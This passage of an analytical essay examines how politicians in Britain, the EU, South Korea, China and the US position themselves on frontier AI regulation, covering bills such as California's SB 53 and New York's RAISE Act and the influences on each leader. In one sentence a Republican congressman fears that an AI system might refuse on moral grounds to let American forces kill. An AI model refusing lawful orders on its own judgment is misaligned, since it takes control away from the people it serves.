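Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the November 2027 summit of the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair that year. Asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government has no timetable for a bill. Waiting for the G20 gives the least willing member a lot of influence. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, but Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed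 global control of AI.

Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was slower to share his alarm. On 1 October, Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that he wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". He also claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the training itself is not banned. By 2 December, two days after Burnham's testimony, Narayan was suggesting that he too worried about extinction, according to Lynch's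 *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (2026). He may have changed his mind or followed Burnham's lead. The government's position on a bill stayed the same.

### The Conservatives and Reform UK in 2026

The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has mostly discussed AI as an economic opportunity. In July 2026 she warned that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain overregulates (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). She was also talking about energy costs and capital markets, and she spoke two months before Coxon resigned, so her remark is evidence of her view of regulation, not of whether she believes the warnings. It is consistent with Sunak's preference for waiting, though she emphasized investment and he had emphasized safety.

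The position of Reform UK, the populist party to the right of the Conservatives, is harder to determine. Its 2024 manifesto did not mention AI. In July 2025 it promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which makes internet platforms protect users from harmful content. The promise suggests that the party dislikes technology regulation, but it objected to the act mainly on free speech grounds, so the promise is weak evidence of how Reform would vote on testing frontier models.

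In Britain, the research organisation NatCen found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think the benefits of various uses of AI outweighed their concerns. NatCen asked about uses such as facial recognition and deciding who receives welfare, which have little to do with extinction. Morgan McSweeney, formerly Downing Street chief of staff under Labour, has said that AI "is not about the left and the right" but about democrats against authoritarians, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. He was urging democracies to embrace the technology, an argument that American Republicans make more often than Democrats do.

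### The European Parliament's votes

The European Union, unlike the US federal government, has a binding law on frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk", a term the law's preamble links to problems of human control, among other dangers. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, so Acme, the hypothetical lab, would already have these duties if it sold its planned model in Europe.

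The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Its members sit in groups of similar parties from different countries. The centre-right, centre-left, liberal and green groups had about 490 seats between them, so more than 30 of the yes votes must have come from groups further to the right or left, or from members without a group. The two groups to the right of the centre-right each had more than 46 members, so not all the members of either group voted against the act.

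Governments and Parliament had their hardest dispute over frontier models four months earlier. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties, for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. A centrist led France, a social democrat led Germany and a right-wing nationalist, Giorgia Meloni, led Italy. Parliament's negotiators, led by an Italian social democrat and a Romanian liberal, insisted on binding duties and largely got them. France had a promising developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, so the wish to protect a national company seems to explain these two governments' positions better than ideology does.

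An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the act's duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and, for AI built into certain products, to August 2028. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Given how many seats each group holds, the vote cannot have split along left–right lines. At least 30 of the yes votes must have come from groups to the right of the centre-right, and at least 70 from the social democrats, greens and left-wing group.

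Members of Parliament could vote for the delay without rejecting the insiders' warnings. The package postponed duties that concern harms such as unfair hiring, and it left the duties on the most powerful models in place. Members also had political reasons to support it that were unrelated to extinction, because it banned apps that make fake nude images of people and many companies were waiting for technical standards that officials had not finished.

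Constantin reported that the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, called for global rules in the week of Coxon's post, before a planned meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, is a German Christian Democrat, so the call came from the centre-right.

### South Korea

South Korea's parties passed a national AI law during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, had declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December the Assembly approved the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The next day, the liberal opposition impeached the acting president as well.

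The AI law therefore won support from parties that agreed on very little else. But it required little of companies. It combined support for the industry with rules on transparency and safety, set a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and took effect only in January 2026. Such a fine would be negligible for a lab as large as Acme. The vote shows that hostile parties can agree on modest AI rules, but not whether they would agree on a costly slowdown.

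### China's official position

Chinese leaders have publicly accepted that AI could become dangerous. China signed the Bletchley declaration, and in October 2023 it published an initiative stating that AI should always remain under human control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. At home, companies must register public chatbots and assess their security, although the authorities care a good deal about political content in applying these rules.

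China has not offered to slow down. In August 2025 its government set a target of more than 70% AI use in key areas by 2027. This official position supports Johnson's prediction that China would carry on, but not Trump's suggestion that the dangers are imaginary. Governments can easily make statements they don't act on, however, and a one-party state can't show how competing parties would divide.

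### Who signed the Paris Call

Governments issued two joint declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published one saying that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Leaders of more than 20 countries and von der Leyen supported it. They asked for safety tests before release and independent evaluations, and proposed studying an international oversight mechanism, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Stubb is a former centre-right prime minister, and the supporters included Germany, which Christian Democrats lead, and Australia, which Labor leads.

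President Emmanuel Macron of France, who had not signed, hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

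| Governments | September declaration, at its launch | Paris Call, by 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Finland, the Netherlands | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, Germany, Spain | Signed | Not listed |
| Britain, France, Japan | Not listed | Signed |
| China, South Korea, the United States | Not listed | Not listed |

The Canadian and Dutch lists of the Paris signatories both include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Sakana AI of Japan appears only on the Canadian list. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

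Developers who signed promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the judgement to them. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and a government can sign it without passing a law, as Burnham did.

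A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition. France and Britain did not join in September but did in November, under the same leaders. Google and Meta had already signed Trump's accord, so they did not refuse every commitment of this kind.

### Is the American division unusual?

The comparison with other countries makes it unlikely that the subject alone produced the American division. Conservatives led the first summit on frontier AI, the European Commission and the September declaration. None of the British or European leaders quoted here called the danger a hoax, as Trump did. That claim set him apart from other politicians who opposed new laws.

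The left does seem somewhat readier to regulate. Labour promised a law in 2024 when the Conservatives did not, and Badenoch's warning about overregulation resembles Republican arguments. But Labour then governed for more than two years without introducing one, and the clearest British disagreement in 2026 was between Labour ministers and a cross-party group of legislators. Europe's dispute over foundation models was similar, with governments of differing politics opposing the European Parliament. Backbenchers can support a ban more easily than ministers, who would have to administer it and are responsible for growth and relations with Washington.

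Timing weakens part of this evidence. The European and South Korean votes on new AI laws took place in 2024, before the warnings became a daily political argument, and American senators sounded united in 2023 too. If the American parties had voted on a modest safety law that year, they might have agreed. Britain in autumn 2026 is the fairest comparison, because its politicians were responding to the same warnings in the same weeks as American politicians. Its prime minister accepted the warnings, and its parties did not split over whether the danger was real. But one country with a Labour government can't show what a British equivalent of Trump would have done in power.

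## What decides how much regulation a political leader supports?

Party is now the best single predictor of how much AI regulation an American politician supports, but it doesn't explain some of the most important decisions. In California and New York, Democratic legislators passed strict bills on frontier AI, but Democratic governors would sign only milder ones. Belief in the insiders' warnings is a poor predictor on its own, because politicians who take the danger seriously disagree about what the government should do.

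At least eight things could influence a leader's choice, and they often work together. For example, a governor may listen to a company because it donates money, employs voters and pays a lot of tax. But each influence should leave somewhat different evidence.

| Possible influence | What should happen if it matters a great deal |
|---|---|
| The leader's own belief about the danger | Leaders who come to fear AI more support stricter rules |
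| Loyalty to a party or president | Politicians change position when their leader does, without new evidence |
| Voters and close races | Candidates in tight contests move towards majority opinion; those who are retiring feel no such pull |
| Donors and lobbyists | The final text leaves out whatever the companies fought hardest |
| Advisers | Policy changes when an adviser arrives, leaves or changes sides |
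| Dependence on AI for growth | Leaders whose economies rely most on AI regulate it least |
| Limited staff and expertise | Leaders copy another government's law, or order a study |
| The powers and duties of the office | Members of one party decide differently in different posts |

### Newsom's veto and his signature

Governor Gavin Newsom of California decided on Scott Wiener's two frontier AI bills exactly a year apart and explained both decisions in writing.

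SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model), according to The Verge Today's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*. Developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the State Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9.

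Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, though he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting, and that it was not based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

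Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report serious dangers, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Acme, the hypothetical lab from earlier, earns about $11 million a day, so it would earn back a $1 million fine in a little over two hours.

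Between the two decisions the bill had changed, and so had the evidence and the politics.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 neither bans the release of dangerous models nor requires a means of shutting them down. But it doesn't meet all of Newsom's objections to the earlier bill. It still defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, and GovTech reported that its disclosure duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Small, specialised models therefore remain outside most of the law, and its rules don't depend on where people use a model. Newsom may have minded these gaps less because a law that requires companies to publish their plans would mislead the public less than a law with the same gaps that was meant to prevent disasters.

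After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report. In June 2025 they concluded that AI had become more capable and that the evidence of its risks had grown. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called their report a "roadmap" for regulating AI. But if greater danger had been his main reason for signing SB 53, he might have been expected to want a stronger bill than SB 1047, and SB 53 was much weaker. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 before he chose her. She was an obvious choice scientifically, but governors influence the advice they get when they choose the experts.

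The politics had changed too. In 2024 Newsom could point to federal work on AI safety under a Democratic president. By the time he signed SB 53, Trump had cancelled Biden's AI order, and Newsom cited the lack of a national framework as a reason for California to act. Business opposition had also softened. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had thanked him for vetoing SB 1047, which it said would have stifled innovation. SB 53 had the backing of some AI companies and won votes from both parties, according to Economic Security Project, whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill. Public opinion is less likely to explain the change. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (Economic Security California Action, 2024) is a campaigner's description, but polls at the time generally showed support for SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

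Because the two bills were different, Newsom's decisions don't show that his position changed. He may always have been willing to make companies disclose their plans, but not to make them liable for disasters or stop them from releasing a model. In that case, he would have vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 in either year.

### Hochul rewrites the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed her state's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June 2025, but she changed most of it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she proposed replacing it with a text almost identical to SB 53. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes, then won back a few of its stricter provisions.

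| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of which developers it covers | Cost of training | Revenue | Cost of computing | Revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Illegal | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
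| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Developers must also describe in detail how they will "handle" risks, whereas Hochul's draft required them only to describe how they would "approach" them. A new state office will oversee the companies. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CIO Dive.

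Hochul justified her changes in her approval message by writing that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That could explain why she removed the ban on releasing unsafe models, since "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard. But it doesn't explain why she cut the fines by 90%. Lowering a fine from $10 million to $1 million doesn't make the bill more specific, though companies would much prefer the lower fine.

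New York's rules gave Governor Hochul unusual leverage, because a governor there can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that she used nearly all the time available before signing. By December the regular session was long over, and the sponsors had to weigh her terms against a probable veto.

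Several things could explain why Hochul copied California. A governor with few AI experts on her staff can save effort by borrowing a law that another state has already negotiated. Companies prefer one set of duties to two, and a lobbyist who had already accepted SB 53 would recommend it. That the sponsors won stricter reporting rules shows only that Hochul was not determined to match California on every point.

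Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Trump had signed his order against state AI laws just over a week before Hochul signed the bill. She responded by accusing the federal government of not caring about the harms of AI. Pressure from a president of the other party may even have made signing more attractive to her.

### Republican governors who defended state laws

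Some Republican governors openly opposed a ban on state AI laws, although loyalty to Trump should have led them to accept it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organised a letter against the 2025 version, in which the governors argued that people would be at risk until basic rules on AI took effect, and that Congress was taking a right away from the states without proper debate. They warned of great changes to jobs and daily life, but not of extinction.

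Ron DeSantis of Florida went further. In November 2025 he called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies and said it would stop states from protecting children, creative work, and local water and power supplies. He then proposed AI rules for Florida. DeSantis had run against Trump for the 2024 nomination and could not seek another term as governor, so he had less to lose than most.

Their office explains much of this, because preemption takes power from governors but not from senators. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since many Republican governors did not sign the letter. Sanders had also campaigned to keep children off social media, so she had probably formed her view of technology companies before anyone asked her about AI.

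### What local and state officials told researchers

There are too few governors to analyze statistically, but Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local elected officials for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They questioned 524 officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, chance could move the gap by about 12 points, so the narrowing is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

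Democrats and Republicans in these surveys expected similar harms and benefits from AI but differed much more over policy. This suggests that how much regulation officials want depends more on their general views about government, which they apply to AI as they would to anything else, than on how dangerous they believe AI is.

Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern among state legislators. In their survey, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% preferred leaving it to industry. Only about 2% of contacted legislators took part, in 2021 and 2022, so the percentages may not describe legislatures today.

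Votes are better evidence than survey answers. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied more than 1,700 votes that state legislators cast on 32 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Liberals and Democrats were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, but there was no clear divide by party or ideology on bills to promote the AI industry. Voting on AI became more partisan over time, and by 2022 the parties were more divided over the average AI bill than over the average bill across all subjects. Trump had not said much about AI by then, so he can't have started the division, although he may have deepened it.

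In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 52% of local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt well enough informed. Officials who know little about AI may wait, copy another government's law, or commission a study. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) classified 3,124 state AI bills and found that about one in four only set up a task force, a study or a report. Well-informed legislators might also choose a study, because it costs little and offends nobody. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or consensus* counted 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which just 33 put specific duties on the companies that develop or deploy AI.

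Officials do respond to information. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021 that sent randomly chosen emails about AI to about 7,300 state legislators. Those who received a story, such as one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, were 30% more likely to click a link or sign up for an online seminar than those who received only a description of the organisation. Factual briefings did no better than stories. The experiment did not measure how legislators voted, but the result suggests that Coxon's personal account could have attracted their attention when technical reports had not.

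Political leaders may also get some of their information from AI. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*).

### How members of Congress divide

In June 2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classified 256 members as positive, critical or mixed, based on their public statements and sponsored bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of the Republicans were critical, and fewer than 15% of the Democrats were positive. Guessing "positive" for every Republican and "critical" for every Democrat would have been right for a little under two-thirds of the members.

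One journalist made these judgements, and about half of Congress had said too little to classify. After she asked members whether she had sorted them correctly, she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked to be moved, to a more positive label. Public positions are partly about image, and Democrats were evidently nervous about looking hostile to the industry. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told her that AI money "obviously affects members of Congress". But some Democrats also feared falling behind China, which would make them cautious even without donations.

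*What Washington says about AGI* looked more directly at belief. It used one AI model to collect members' statements and another to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The models found nothing substantial for 151 members. About 20 members, from both parties, clearly took the idea seriously. Those most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats. The paper describes its scores as noisy.

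The quotations are more useful than the scores because they show members of Congress drawing opposite conclusions from similar fears. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, thought humankind might have been better off without AI, but concluded that it was too late to stop and the United States had to win the race. Persuading Westerman that AI is even more dangerous might only make him want the United States to develop it faster.

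Technical training doesn't determine how much regulation a member supports either. Beyer, Ted Lieu and the physicist Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, were among the members most worried about AI safety, and all three had a scientific or technical background. But Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, defended the ten-year ban on state AI laws before he helped write the FRONTIER Act. His expertise seems to have affected the kind of rules he wanted more than whether he wanted any.

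Members of both parties who say they are worried about AI may have different worries, so a rule that reassures one member could alarm another. At a congressional round table in April 2026, one Democrat feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill.

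The parties agreed more about extreme risks before they settled into their present positions. In 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a framework to prevent AI from helping to make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). Romney was about to retire, and all four senators focused on dangers that are easily treated as national security issues, an area where Republicans more readily accept a role for government.

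### Whom Trump listens to

Trump's best-known advisers on AI, David Sacks and Jensen Huang, both oppose strict regulation. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) links their advice to his wish to outpace China and to the American economy's increasing dependence on AI. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left at the White House lunch on 29 September, according to a seating chart described in Kinnard's *'We can't stifle it'* (2026). Amodei was also in the room, so Trump had access to the opposite view.

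Trump's basic position cannot have come from Sacks. Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order in December 2023, a year before he appointed Sacks, and he kept opposing new rules after Sacks left the White House. Presidents choose advisers who already agree with them, so their agreement is poor evidence that Sacks influenced Trump. Sacks may have had more influence on the details, or on other Republicans by giving them an argument. Basu noted that Mike Johnson echoed him.

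Huang's influence is easier to see in Trump's reversal on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence. Huang lobbied Trump in person, and in July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. That December Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. If beating China had been his only aim, he probably would not have allowed the sale of better chips. Trump had other reasons besides Huang's advice, since Sacks argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and the government stood to earn money. But the reversal came after Huang's lobbying, which makes it better evidence of an adviser's influence than anything Trump has decided about safety rules.

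The economy gives Trump his own reason to avoid strict rules. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although he expected that other investment would have partly replaced it. On the day of the lunch, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. Because his advisers, his donors, the stock market and his fear of China all gave him reasons to regulate safety lightly, nobody can tell from his decisions which of them he would have followed if they had conflicted.

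### Same party, different choices

The Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley took different positions on AI regulation despite having much in common. Cruz suspected the labs of seeking regulation to protect themselves from competition, while Hawley wanted the government to test their models. Both are lawyers who clerked for a chief justice, both have presidential ambitions, and both won re-election in 2024, so neither's Senate seat is up again until 2030. They had also heard the same statements from the president.

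Hawley's and Cruz's older views about companies and government probably explain that difference more than anything either man learned about AI. Hawley opened an investigation into Google as Missouri's attorney general in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and later applied his distrust of technology companies to AI. Cruz had long been suspicious of regulators. Neither a close race nor party loyalty can explain the difference, but economic growth might, because Texas has attracted far more AI investment than Missouri. Cruz also chaired the Commerce Committee, which made him a more important target for lobbyists.

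Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, shows what a senator may do when he isn't facing another election. Two days after announcing that he would not run again, he cast the only vote to keep the ban on state AI laws. In 2026 he rejected Trump's word "hoax". Both positions were probably sincere, because he no longer needed voters or donors for a campaign. They are also consistent, since a person can believe in the danger and still think that the fifty states are the wrong bodies to deal with it.

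Mike Rogers, by contrast, faced a close race in Michigan when he called for a slowdown. Amodei's essay may have persuaded him, as he said, or he may have wanted votes, and a single statement during a campaign can't show which.

Democrats differ as well. Wiener represented San Francisco, the city with perhaps the most to lose if AI companies left, and wrote the strictest state bill of its time. Newsom, a former mayor of the same city, vetoed it. Their different offices might explain the disagreement better than dependence on AI for growth does. A governor answers for jobs and tax revenue across the whole state and gets the blame if companies leave, while the author of a bill gets credit even if it fails. Legislators may also vote for a stricter bill than they want because they expect the governor to soften it.

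Ties to the industry don't reliably predict a Democrat's position either. In January 2026, advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to large technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Lieu, one of those leaders, later sponsored the kill-switch bill.

Companies sometimes lobby for regulation. Jacobson and colleagues describe how bail insurers helped write Idaho's 2019 law on algorithms that judge whether a defendant should go free before trial. The algorithms threatened the insurers' business. Idaho's Republican legislature passed the law unanimously. In Colorado, insurers united against a bill on the use of AI in insurance, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some Republicans voted for limits on facial recognition, which only two witnesses had opposed.

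### Telling the explanations apart

Of the explanations tested, party and general views about government have the most support. They predict votes in state legislatures and positions in Congress, and they fit the finding that officials disagree more about rules than about risks. But researchers can't easily separate the effects of party from those of general views, because conservatives mostly become Republicans and then hear mainly from other Republicans. The evidence that the office a leader holds also matters comes from the two Democratic governors and the Republican governors who opposed preemption.

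Belief in existential risk from AI only partly explains how much regulation a leader supports. It seems necessary for the most extreme policy, since hardly anyone would ban superintelligence without fearing it, but it isn't enough to make a leader support milder rules. Voters' influence is hard to detect, which makes sense when so few of them voted on AI. Limited expertise explains why leaders delay or copy others better than it explains which side they take.

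Donations, lobbying and concern for growth are the hardest influences to separate. Newsom and Hochul both ended up with laws that lacked the duties companies disliked most. They may have wanted to please donors, feared losing jobs, or found the companies' arguments convincing, and any of these motives would have produced the same text. Private records could help separate them. For example, lobbying would be a more likely cause of Hochul's lower fines if the figure first appeared in a company's email than if her staff had drafted it before any company asked.

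Researchers could also test this by comparing what members of Congress say and how they vote before and after they announce that they are retiring. A member who starts supporting strict rules after the announcement was probably holding back because of voters, donors or party leaders. One case would prove little, but dozens of members leave in every election cycle, so researchers could look for a pattern.

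An experiment could isolate the effect of expertise. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes randomly providing information about bills to legislators in a Southern state to see whether it changed their positions. A researcher could do the same with a briefing on frontier AI and then check recorded votes instead of relying on the 2% who answer surveys. If briefed Republicans and Democrats both came to fear AI more but voted as before, something other than ignorance would be the obstacle to regulation.

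Trump could provide the best test of whether loyalty determines how much regulation Republicans support. If he asked Congress to turn the September accord into law, and Republicans who had opposed mandatory audits began to support them within days, neither new evidence about AI nor a change in their voters could explain the shift. Cruz's vote would be especially informative, because he objects that regulation protects the largest companies, and those companies signed the accord.
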